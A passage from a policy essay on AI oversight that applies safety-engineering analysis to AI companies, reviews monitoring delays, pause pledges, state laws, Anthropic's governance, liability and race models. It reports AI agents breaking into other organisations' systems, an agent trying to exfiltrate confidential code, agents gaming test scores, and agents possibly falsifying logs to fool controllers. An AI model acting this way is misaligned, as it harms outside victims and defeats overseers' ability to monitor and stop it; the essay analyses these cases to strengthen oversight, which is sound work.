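Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change is also less reassuring about attackers than about the economy. A bank may spend years deciding how to use a new model, while a criminal can start using it the day it is released. The forecast would still be right about most users even if a few malicious ones moved much faster, and a few may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

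Speed matters even more with a contagious disease. Suppose, for illustration, that infections double every five days and health authorities respond 30 days later than planned. The delay allows six more doublings, so the outbreak is 64 times as large when they respond. Better hospitals cannot easily make up for that. Bernardi and colleagues, who favour more adaptation, acknowledge that some harms could become permanent if the pathway to them goes unchecked even temporarily.

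Restricting users complements protecting the people they could harm when defenders can finish their work before the restriction expires. If open-weight models take six months to match a new hacking ability, software companies may be able to find and repair many weaknesses in that time. Fitting air filters in a country's schools and hospitals would take years, so a six-month restriction would only postpone the danger. Governments would need to start on such slow defences well before an AI system can give expert help with a pathogen. If a capability could cause irreversible harm, it is also worth restricting for as long as possible, even if some people get around the restriction.

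### When there is no user to stop

Acting on users doesn't stop an AI system that harms people without a user's direction, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Keeping a model away from the public doesn't help if the model is dangerous while its developers are testing it.

Protecting potential victims can still help, as Hugging Face's own defences did in July. But threats of punishment, which are part of avoidance, have no obvious effect on an AI system. Defences that stop today's agents may also fail against an agent much more capable than the people defending.

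In a gradual loss of control, a company that monitored accounts would find no misuse to stop. For this case, Bernardi and colleagues propose other kinds of adaptation. Regulators could limit automation in high-stakes roles until AI systems have proved trustworthy, institutions could require a human to approve major decisions, and governments could remove AI systems that were making harmful decisions. These measures restrict what institutions may delegate, and they depend on people keeping enough knowledge and authority to resume making the decisions themselves.

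## Changing what developers and companies do

People inside an AI company decide how to test a model, how closely to watch it and whether to release it before anyone outside the company uses it. Developers can write a better test or notice that an agent has reached the internet, but the company sets their deadlines and budgets and decides who may stop a test or delay a release.

A measure aimed at developers can fail because of what the company does, and the reverse is also true. If a company allows two weeks for tests that need six, better-trained testers will still miss things. If executives promise to stop whenever a serious fault appears, the promise will achieve little unless a developer can find the fault and tell someone who can act on it. Safety engineers have a method for analysing how instructions and information move between these levels.

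### Accidents as failures of control

Most accident models trace a chain of events. Leveson (2004), an engineer at MIT, argued that such models suit accidents caused by broken parts and fairly simple systems, but were becoming less adequate for newer technology. Her alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as keeping a system within safe limits. An accident happens when the people or devices responsible fail to enforce those limits. *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016) quotes Leveson as locating this failure "at each level" of the organisations that develop and operate a system.

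The person, team or computer program that enforces a limit is called a controller. It issues control actions, such as an order to stop, and receives feedback about the results. It uses the feedback to form a process model, which is its picture of what is going on, and chooses its next action based on that model. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft that crashed while landing. Its legs vibrated as they unfolded, which set off the touchdown signal. The computer's process model then wrongly showed the craft on the ground, so the computer switched off the thruster while the craft was still in the air. This could happen without either the sensor or the computer breaking.

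The same loop exists in a company. A board instructs executives, who give developers goals and resources, and developers configure the AI system. Reports go back up the same chain. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that shares its title with Leveson's 2012 book, extends the hierarchy up to regulators, courts and the public.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is STAMP's method for finding hazards. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the controllers and the connections between them. Next, they ask how each control action could be unsafe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists four possibilities: nobody takes the action, someone takes it when it does harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analysts work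 out why each of these might happen.

Leveson continues her criticism of older tools in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), which includes standard probabilistic risk assessment among the methods whose assumptions about causes are no longer complete. That criticism applies to the earlier comparison of links, which multiplied probabilities.

### A stop command that comes too late

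*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents, whose engineers use an agent to write code. The engineers direct the agent, and both change the company's code. A safety team oversees the engineers and the agent. The losses to prevent include losing human control over that code and the infrastructure it runs. The unsafe actions found in the analysis include a command to stop the agent that arrives after the agent has done damage.

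For example, suppose an agent makes a dangerous change to the company's code at 10:00. The monitor reads the agent's work only after the session ends at 11:00, and its alert reaches the safety team at 11:30. The team needs a manager's permission to stop the agent. At 11:45, an engineer who doesn't know about the alert approves the change, and it becomes part of the system that the company relies on. The team gets permission at 12:30.

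The control action here is the stop command. The missing feedback is any report on the agent between 10:00 and 11:30, when the safety team's process model was that the agent was doing its job. The unsafe decision is to leave the agent running while the team waits for permission, and the loss follows at 11:45. Halving the alert time would move the stop only to 12:15, which is still too late. Letting the safety team stop the agent without waiting for permission would move the stop to 11:30, in time to prevent the loss.

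Delays of this kind occur in practice. Carlucci and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI both say they monitor agents after a session, and the public documents suggest a delay of about 30 minutes. In OpenAI's incident of 20 September, most of the delay came after the monitor raised an alert.

Mylius describes a case in which better monitoring would not help. Staff learn that an agent has tried to send confidential code outside the company, but they put off shutting it down because the company wants an important research project finished. They tell themselves that closer monitoring will be enough. The security staff who disagree lack the authority to overrule the research leaders. The developers already have all the information they need, so the change has to come from the company.

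### What applications to AI have found

Several research groups have tried STPA on AI. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied it to a system that warns of sepsis in premature babies, one that sets insulin doses, and tools that generate images from text. They found that the steps carried over but needed adapting, partly because people can disagree about what counts as harm from an AI system, whereas they agree that a plane crash is harmful. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) used the method to map who oversees the algorithms listed in public registers.

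Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method to look for gaps in leading AI companies' published safety policies. The policies cover monitoring and access controls in much more detail than who is in charge of them. They name nobody as responsible for pausing or restricting the use of a model, assessing catastrophic risk or reporting incidents. They give one role the authority to widen a model's use inside the company, but none the authority to narrow it. The companies may have filled these roles without saying so, but outsiders cannot check whether a pause rule would work if they don't know who would invoke it.

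A third method is to examine how good safeguards decay in ordinary use. Over several months, a company might grant more exceptions to its access rules, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while agents produce more code. If the reviewers can properly examine 100 changes a day and the agents' daily output rises from 100 to 400, three-quarters of the changes no longer get a proper review, although the written policy is the same. Each adjustment may be reasonable, but they all loosen the safeguards at the same time, which can also lead to common-cause failure. Replacing the model can have a similar effect immediately, because the company tuned its monitors to the old one.

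None of this shows that STPA prevents accidents at AI companies. Carlucci and colleagues relied on documents describing how the work is supposed to happen, and they acknowledge that they have not confirmed their findings in practice. They did not rank the hazards because the data needed to estimate likelihood are not public, and they note that other analysts could reasonably have drawn a different control structure. Mylius has called for a company to run a trial and track its costs. The best evidence he cites on costs comes from ordinary software at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that had contributed to past failures. In hindsight, they judged that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

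The method also has limits that more data would not remove. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) says that its version does not address alignment or whether anyone should train more capable systems, and that nobody yet knows whether it would work for AGI. *Engineering a Safer World* notes that a capable agent can act on the people and systems meant to control it, for example by falsifying logs. The vibrating legs of a spacecraft, by contrast, do not adapt to engineers' precautions. STPA is therefore more useful for finding an inexpensive organisational fix, such as giving the safety team authority to stop an agent, than for estimating how much that fix would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

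### How far companies have bound themselves

People who raise an alarm may be allowed to speak and still fail to change the outcome. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what past disasters could teach the AI industry, cites the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but pressure to launch prevailed at NASA and its contractor. According to the study, what matters is whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat such a concern as decisive, so that nobody has to win the argument each time.

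An AI company can make that kind of commitment through a policy that sets out when it will stop. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Displacement is a reasonable argument for this change, since a pause could send customers to a less careful rival. But a company is least likely to have a significant lead in a close race, so the new policy protects people least when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

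Both Anthropic and OpenAI did stop some work later that year, after discovering that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run of that kind until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced another pause, covering training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported.

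These pauses are evidence that companies will accept some delay to correct a specific fault. They are weaker evidence that a company would pause for long, or alone. Each company decided for itself what to pause and when to resume. The August pauses also overlapped or nearly did, so neither company was paused for long while its closest rival continued at full speed. Anthropic weakened its written pledge in February and then paused some work anyway, which suggests that such pledges are a poor guide to what a company will do.

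Kroll and colleagues expect self-regulation to work when safety serves a company's long-term interest, as when preventing failures also keeps its service running. They argue that when safety conflicts with both short-term and long-term interests, only outside forces such as regulation can make a company act safely. A break-in traced to a company's agents damages its reputation, so some precautions will serve its long-term interest. A precaution against a catastrophe that the company thinks unlikely, and whose victims would mostly be strangers, will more often conflict with both interests.

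### Outside evaluators

A company that assesses its own safety can overlook a fault or choose not to report it. Outside evaluators can help if they have access to the right information and someone has to respond to their findings. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed in September 2026 to hosting outside evaluators within the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. But a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can usually end the arrangement or limit it to a narrow task, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood.

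Evaluators also need more than a policy document and one set of test results. To detect the slow decay of safeguards, Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies regularly report measurements such as the time between an alert and a response, the number of exceptions to access rules, and the amount of AI-written code per reviewer. Publishing the full figures could help an attacker, so they suggest publishing summaries and giving the complete data to an auditor in confidence.

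A company can mislead an assessor with accurate evidence, as Boeing did with aviation regulators. Kroll and colleagues recount that Boeing defended a new subsystem on its 737 MAX by citing the subsystem's good record on a military tanker. The two versions differed in important ways, Boeing did not explain the differences to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. An AI company could make a similar mistake by citing a model's good behaviour as a chatbot to justify letting it run for days as an agent.

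Kroll and colleagues warn that audits and documents can become rituals that leave the danger unchanged. But they reject the idea that AI is a disaster in itself, and their evidence comes from industries where investigators could study accidents after they happened. This evidence supports their claims about how organisations fail more strongly than any claim about the probability of an AI catastrophe.

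### Incident response and employees who speak up

Companies can prepare for failures. In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has failed and lists the reasons, which lets people voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. Engineers can also disable part of a working system to see whether their colleagues notice and recover. An AI company could use the same technique to measure how long its staff take to stop an agent. Mylius adds that companies could share the failures they foresee with governments, which could then rehearse their own response.

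When the normal reporting line fails, an employee may have to go around it. Whistleblower protection laws make this less dangerous for the employee, but they do not give the recipient of a report any power to act. Kroll and colleagues conclude from the Challenger case that dissenters need protected channels, standing in the organisation and a real ability to affect decisions. Appointing an official critic seems to do little. In experiments on group decisions, people told to play devil's advocate had limited effect because the others knew the dissent was not sincere.

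Whistleblowing works best against a danger that one person can recognise. Before the Hugging Face break-in, different teams at OpenAI each had part of the evidence, so an employee willing to speak might not have known there was anything serious to report. Protected reporting would still help if many people sent in small observations and someone had the job of comparing them. Kroll and colleagues point to aviation and medicine, where such schemes already protect people who report hazards.

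AI researchers have another source of influence, because companies compete hard to hire them. A company that seems careless about safety may lose staff to one that takes it more seriously. Employees can also press for change together, as some did by signing an open letter on the pace of AI development. But when employees leave over safety, the company can be left with fewer people who would object. *Engineering a Safer World* warns that automating AI research will leave fewer humans in the process and therefore fewer potential whistleblowers. If so, employee pressure will weaken as AI systems take over more of the work.

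### Laws aimed at the company

Three American states have turned some of these voluntary practices into legal duties. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that all three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The laws apply to companies based elsewhere if people in the state can use their models. The European Union's AI Act covers more models because its strictest rules for general-purpose AI start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold.

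| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report incidents | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits and anonymous reporting channels | Disclosure statements and a ban on false statements from 1 January 2027, the rest from 1 January 2028 |
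| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose AI | Providers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | Document models; for the most capable ones, assess and reduce systemic risks | August 2025, with powers to fine from August 2026 |

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains that the auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework. State officials will receive the full report, and the public will receive a redacted summary. Companies will also have to report a critical incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. None of these duties begins until 2028. Such an audit would probably catch a company that promised to monitor its tests and did not, but it could do little about a company whose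 framework promised too little in the first place.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, left out the audits, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) recounts. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry. Companies can therefore influence how strictly a safety law regulates them.

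By mid-September 2026, California's Governor Newsom had signed bills on independent auditing, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that one of them, SB 813, sets up a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and that a court may take an audit into account if someone later sues the company. Another bill requires AI auditors to register from 2029, but neither requires AI companies to have an audit.

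On 18 September Newsom also ordered state agencies to consider mandatory verification, auditors based inside companies and emergency shutdown powers. California published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. They include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). They are proposals for legislation, so companies do not yet have to follow them.

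The federal government may try to block state laws. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that discourages states from regulating AI, and Moses reports that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's laws. If the state laws survive, they may set a national standard. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to follow the strictest common rules everywhere instead of varying their practices by state. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and published a governance framework designed to match all three laws.

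### Regulating the company, the model or the use

Entity-based regulation places duties on a company as a whole instead of on a particular model or use. The American laws mix these approaches. The computing power used to train a model determines which companies they cover, but most of the duties concern how those companies operate. The EU has rules for general-purpose models and separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. A July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028.

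The main argument for regulating the company is that much of the danger arises from decisions that can't be discovered by examining a single model or use. For example, rules about released models or customers' use would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Testing the models involved might have shown that they would attack other systems, but not that on-call staff thought it safe to let the tests continue. Duties on the company can cover all its models, including those it uses only internally.

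Company-level duties may also stay relevant for longer than rules that apply to models above a fixed threshold. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047 argued that such a threshold could end up covering routine models while missing smaller ones made dangerous by more efficient training. The first problem may occur soon, as Mondaq cites projections that the number of models above 10²⁶ operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A duty to name the person who can stop a test does not go out of date this way. But a law still has to say which companies it covers, and a revenue threshold would miss a small company with a dangerous model.

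The most serious objection to relying on company-level rules is that they don't cover every developer. A small laboratory, a university or a developer beyond the law's reach may release an open-weight model that soon matches the leading ones, and duties on the leading companies could push some dangerous work towards these developers. Company-level rules are therefore better suited to preventing loss of control inside the leading laboratories, where the most capable systems appear first, than to preventing misuse by people who can wait for an open model.

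People also disagree about how much the law should tell companies to do. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours mandatory transparency as a starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend a similar approach for California. Companies would design their own safety practices but would have to disclose the evidence, and public bodies would have the means to check it. They see this as a way to learn what later laws should require, and think California will need stronger evaluation and fuller incident reports. Moses objects that no California law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release.

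Transparency works slowly because someone has to notice a problem in the documents, and then regulators, customers or courts have to make the company correct it. An AI catastrophe might leave no time to revise the law. But a detailed technical standard written in 2026 could require tests that are of little use to officials assessing the models of 2028.

The control structure offers a way to narrow this disagreement, because a law can require that a company be able to stop and still let it choose how to build and test its models. Lawmakers could require a named person with the authority to halt any test, monitoring of internal models, and unannounced drills that measure how long a halt takes. Officials could check all of these without predicting what the next model will be able to do. The company would still decide when a danger was serious enough to stop for, and that decision is the most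 exposed to pressure from investors and rivals.

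## Shareholders, investors and liability

Shareholders usually elect a company's board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders can also vote on proposals, such as one demanding a safety report. Investors have influence even without a vote, because a company that spends billions of dollars on computing power needs their money. When investors expect fast growth and bid up the share price, managers who deliver growth become richer, and the company can raise the same sum by selling fewer shares.

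Caution can therefore cost a company money even before it drives away any customers. If investors pay 10% less for a company's shares because they fear it will hold back profitable products, the company has to sell about 11% more shares to raise the same sum. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because the company has a legal duty to consider more than their profits.

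### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company is a public benefit corporation, a type of company under Delaware law. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The company divides ownership and control among five classes of shares.

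| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One vote per share, adding up to 49.9% on general matters |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires it |

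The founders' extra votes are new, and The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* says the plan is meant to insulate them from outside shareholders. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share and a majority normally decides, so the chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not control it alone. The share keeps its 50.1% however many new shares the company issues, but it can lapse if fewer than three eligible founders remain.

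The founders also own ordinary shares, which give each of them another 1.6% of the votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven vote the same way, they have about 61% of the votes on general matters. A shareholder proposal to slow down dangerous research would fail if the founders opposed it, even if every other investor supported it.

Suppose tests show that a new Anthropic model tends to break into other companies' systems, but the managers want to keep training it. The board could order them to stop. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. If the board did nothing, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could replace the directors the trust had elected. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five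 trustees, with arrangements meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company.

But the trust does not run the company, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. The trustees would have to learn of the danger, agree to act, find new directors and rely on them to overrule the managers. That might work against a danger that grows over many months, but at OpenAI only about six weeks passed between the first sighting of the agents' message board and the break-in at Hugging Face.

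An empty seat can also weaken the trust by leaving it without a majority on the board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats before the listing. One of the four was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie.

It is also unclear whether the trust has the final say. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. In Anthropic's earlier certificate of incorporation, loops found no such power for shareholders, but expected the company to amend it again before the listing. The agreement that governs the trust is not public. If Mowshowitz is right, people who work for the company have the final say, since all seven founders hold senior jobs there. They may care more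 about safety than an outside investor would, but they would be judging their own decisions.

Insulating managers from shareholders lowers the risk only if the managers are more careful than the shareholders. Anthropic's founders could use their votes to resist demands for caution as well as demands for faster growth. The founders also have a large financial interest in growth. After the offering, Dario Amodei held about 237 million ordinary shares and options, worth roughly $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November.

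OpenAI has a nonprofit foundation, but Axios considers Anthropic's legal duty to balance profit with the public benefit "a bigger deal". Such a duty gives directors a defence if they put safety ahead of profit, but it doesn't force them to, because they decide the balance. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are evidence that its managers can stop a project, but not that a foundation could force them to stop one.

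### Money without votes

Suppliers and lenders can pressure a company in ways its shareholders cannot. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic expected to net about $117 billion from its share offering and a simultaneous private sale. Some of this came from its suppliers. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, which reduced the amount of further financing Anthropic could request from it. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion. A supplier that owns shares in its customer can profit from the customer's expansion through both its sales and the share price.

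Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at that rate. Revenue had grown by 45% in three months, and if it keeps growing, the company may meet its commitments comfortably. A long pause would interrupt that growth, and although the founders can outvote other shareholders, the company would still have to pay for the computing power.

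Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash before the offering, so it can afford a pause of several weeks, like the one in August, far more easily than a pause of several years. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will ask investors for patience during its first years on the stock market while it spends billions.

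In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. The warning makes it harder for investors to complain later, but it does not commit the company to giving up anything. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He also reads the filing as a sign that Anthropic will not slow AI development unless the rest of the industry does.

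### Making owners pay for harm

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, is the main way to make owners bear losses that would otherwise fall on strangers. A company that expects to pay for an accident can save money by preventing it. The company can use its knowledge of its own systems to find the cheapest precaution, which legislators may not know about.

Lawsuits have already made AI companies pay for some harms. Curl and Rozenshtein mention Clearview AI, which collected billions of images from the internet to build a facial recognition database. A lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law and the privacy laws of several other states ended in a $50 million settlement.

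A catastrophe could cost far more than any company is worth. If a company worth W has a probability p of causing harm H, the most it can expect to pay in damages is

p × the smaller of H and W

If a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $10 billion in damages because it cannot pay more than it is worth. A precaution costing $20 billion that halved the probability would prevent $50 billion of expected harm but save the owners only $5 billion, so they would lose money by paying for it. The threat of damages is no greater for $100 trillion of harm than for $1 trillion.

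Suing the shareholders would not normally recover damages that the company cannot pay, because shareholders have limited liability. They can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. A catastrophe might also leave no working court to hear the case.

Courts sometimes award punitive damages, which are set above the victim's loss to punish or deter. After a $10 trillion harm these would achieve nothing, because compensation alone would take everything the company had. They could add to the deterrent only if courts imposed them earlier, after smaller incidents that might have become much worse. But a judge would then have to estimate how much worse. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, there was no agreed figure for the larger disaster that the same behaviour might have caused.

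Governments could instead require AI companies to buy insurance. An insurer would charge for the risk every year, whether or not anything went wrong, and could refuse to cover a company that did not monitor its internal tests. In the example, $1 trillion of cover would cost at least $10 billion a year. Insurance could pay for damage beyond what the company is worth, but only up to what the insurer itself has. Premiums would be hard to set because there are no past AI catastrophes to base them on. If the insurer charged too little, the company would have less reason to be careful than it would without insurance.

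Victims also have to show that the company owed them a duty and that its conduct caused their loss. OpenAI is disputing that it owed such a duty in the lawsuit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Causation would be harder to prove if an attacker had used several models, or if institutions had gradually handed control to systems from many companies.

Liability therefore gives the strongest incentive to prevent harms that are large enough to hurt the company but small enough for it to pay for. Laws that impose duties on companies before any harm occurs do not have this limit, although fines for breaking those laws do.

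### A loss that every investor shares

A catastrophe that ruined the economy would lower the value of most of an investor's shares, even if nobody sued. This may not give investors enough reason to avoid it, because each can assume that a single company's decisions barely affect the danger.

Suppose there are 100 equal companies, and a catastrophe would cost their owners $10 trillion in total, shared equally. Each company can make $50 million by expanding, but this adds 0.01 percentage points to the probability of the catastrophe. Each expansion creates $1 billion of expected losses, of which the company's own owners bear only $10 million, so they gain $40 million. If all 100 companies expand, they make $5 billion in profit and create $100 billion in expected losses. The owners may know about the danger and pay less for shares because of it, but none of them can remove it by holding back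 alone.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies this problem in a mathematical model of an economy. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements but writes in his own name. In the model, companies give computing capacity to AI agents. An agent uses some of it for productive work and diverts the rest to an unauthorised task, such as scoring well on a test without doing what its owner wanted. The agent values both the company's profit and its own score. The owner cares only about profit but cannot directly control how the agent uses the capacity.

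Diversion also raises the probability of a common loss, an event that destroys part of the whole economy's output. If X is the total capacity diverted, the probability is

q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where ξ measures how sensitive the danger is to diversion.

Market prices restrain the agents to some extent. When agents divert more AI work from useful tasks, companies need fewer employees at the current wage, so wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives an agent that cares partly about profit a reason to return to useful work.

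The risk of a common loss weakens this restraint, because such a loss would reduce the company's profit but not the agent's score. As the loss becomes more likely, useful work offers the agent less compared with the score, so the agent diverts more capacity, which makes the loss more likely still. In one of Pinter's examples, with ξ equal to 5, the economy can settle with about 3% of capacity diverted or with about 87%. The formula gives a probability of common loss of about 14% in the first case and 99% in the second. The technology is the same in both cases, but the agents behave differently because they expect different levels of danger.

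Pinter then asks how much capacity investors would choose to install. Investors account for their own exposure by paying less for investments that the common loss would damage. But each company is so small that they ignore its effect on the probability of that loss, which is the hazard externality. They also ignore that expansion by all companies raises wages, which makes diversion more attractive. In a numerical example with one industry, the market installs 1 unit of capacity, while human welfare would be highest at about 0.86. On the model's scale of welfare, the last bit of capacity takes 0.200 to install and brings society only 0.141.

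This result, which seems to support a tax or limit on AI investment, can reverse when there are two industries. Suppose one makes devices, the other makes software, and consumers want both together. More AI capacity in the device industry makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, which can draw software agents back to useful work and may reduce total diversion. In Pinter's example, a small charge on capacity in one industry raises welfare, while a charge on the other lowers it. A government would need to know a good deal about both industries to choose the right one to charge.

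In the model, if owners could control AI systems well enough to prevent diversion altogether, the gap between what investors choose and what is best for society would disappear, and so would the reason to restrict investment. But spending more on checking the agents does not always help. When every company does it, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the benefit. If all companies moved a little money from new capacity to checking, welfare could rise, but somebody would have to coordinate the shift.

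Pinter had no data on the size of these effects, so he asked leading AI models for plausible values. Their central answers imply a single outcome with fairly little diversion, and little extra diversion from the common danger, but their adverse scenarios imply much larger losses. Pinter acknowledges that this evidence is weak, and it comes from the kind of system whose behaviour is in question. The assumption that every company is tiny also fits the AI industry badly, because a few companies build the most capable systems and each could noticeably change the probability of a catastrophe. Their owners would therefore count some of the added danger, but only the part that falls on them.

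Investors who own shares in many companies would take more of the harm into account. In the example with 100 companies, a fund that held an equal share of each would lose money if they all expanded, so it would have a financial reason to vote against expansion. At a company like Anthropic, it would not have enough votes to stop expansion. Even if it did, it would be protecting its clients' money, and a catastrophe would also kill or impoverish people who own no shares.

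### The windfall clause

Liability and insurance are meant to make a catastrophe more expensive for owners. A windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would instead make winning the AI race less valuable. AI companies would promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. A company that expects to give away most of those profits has less reason to take risks to earn them.

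Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add this promise to an earlier model of a race between AI companies. In the race, precautions slow a company down. The level of safety, s, is the probability that the winner's system does not cause a disaster, which would leave every company with nothing. Enmity, e, measures how bad it is for a company to lose to a rival, from 0 (no worse than winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If everyone knows that the leader is ahead by a margin Δ, the leader chooses

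s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a bigger margin can afford more safety, and a leader that dreads losing chooses less.

The clause makes losing less painful, because the winner shares the prize with causes that the losers may also value. If companies pledge a share τ of the windfall, it multiplies their enmity by

(1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

where d measures how much they dislike the chosen causes, on the same scale as enmity. The table applies these formulas to an invented race in which e is 0.8, the leader's margin is 0.2 and d is 0.2. A payoff of 1 means winning without a disaster and keeping the whole prize.

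| Share pledged | Probability of avoiding disaster | Winner's expected payoff | Loser's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 80% | 100% | 0.84 | 0.68 |

Even the winner does better after pledging 80% of the prize, because without the pledge there is a 75% chance that a disaster will destroy the prize. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain from joining the pledge under a wide range of conditions, and more often when the race is more dangerous. Companies rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead.

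The result depends on the companies' attitude to the donations. If they disliked the causes as much as they disliked a disaster, d and the fraction would both be 1, and the clause would change nothing. Two companies whose owners have opposing ideas about how to benefit humanity might struggle to agree on where the money should go.

A company would also hesitate to sign alone. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has joined, so that no company gives up part of the prize while a rival keeps all of it. This removes the risk of signing first, but it lets any single company block the arrangement by refusing to join. A winner might also break its promise later, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn that it could be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

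O'Keefe and colleagues expected companies to accept the clause partly because such profits seemed unlikely, so the promise would cost them little at the time. That argument is weaker now. KSL reports that Anthropic expected a valuation of about $1.5 trillion when it filed to sell shares. Investors who pay that much are probably paying partly for a chance of exceptional profits, and they would value the shares less if the company promised most of those profits to someone else.

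## How competition raises risk: models and experiments

Bova and colleagues based their analysis of the windfall clause on an older model of an AI race, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). The model shows how competing teams can end up taking risks that none of them wants. Economists have since added time, commercial prizes and the price of computing power, and two researchers have tested how people behave in a simplified race. Nobody has measured how much competition between real AI companies adds to the risk of catastrophe, so the models and the experiment are only tentative evidence of what would make a race more or less dangerous.

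### A race between two teams

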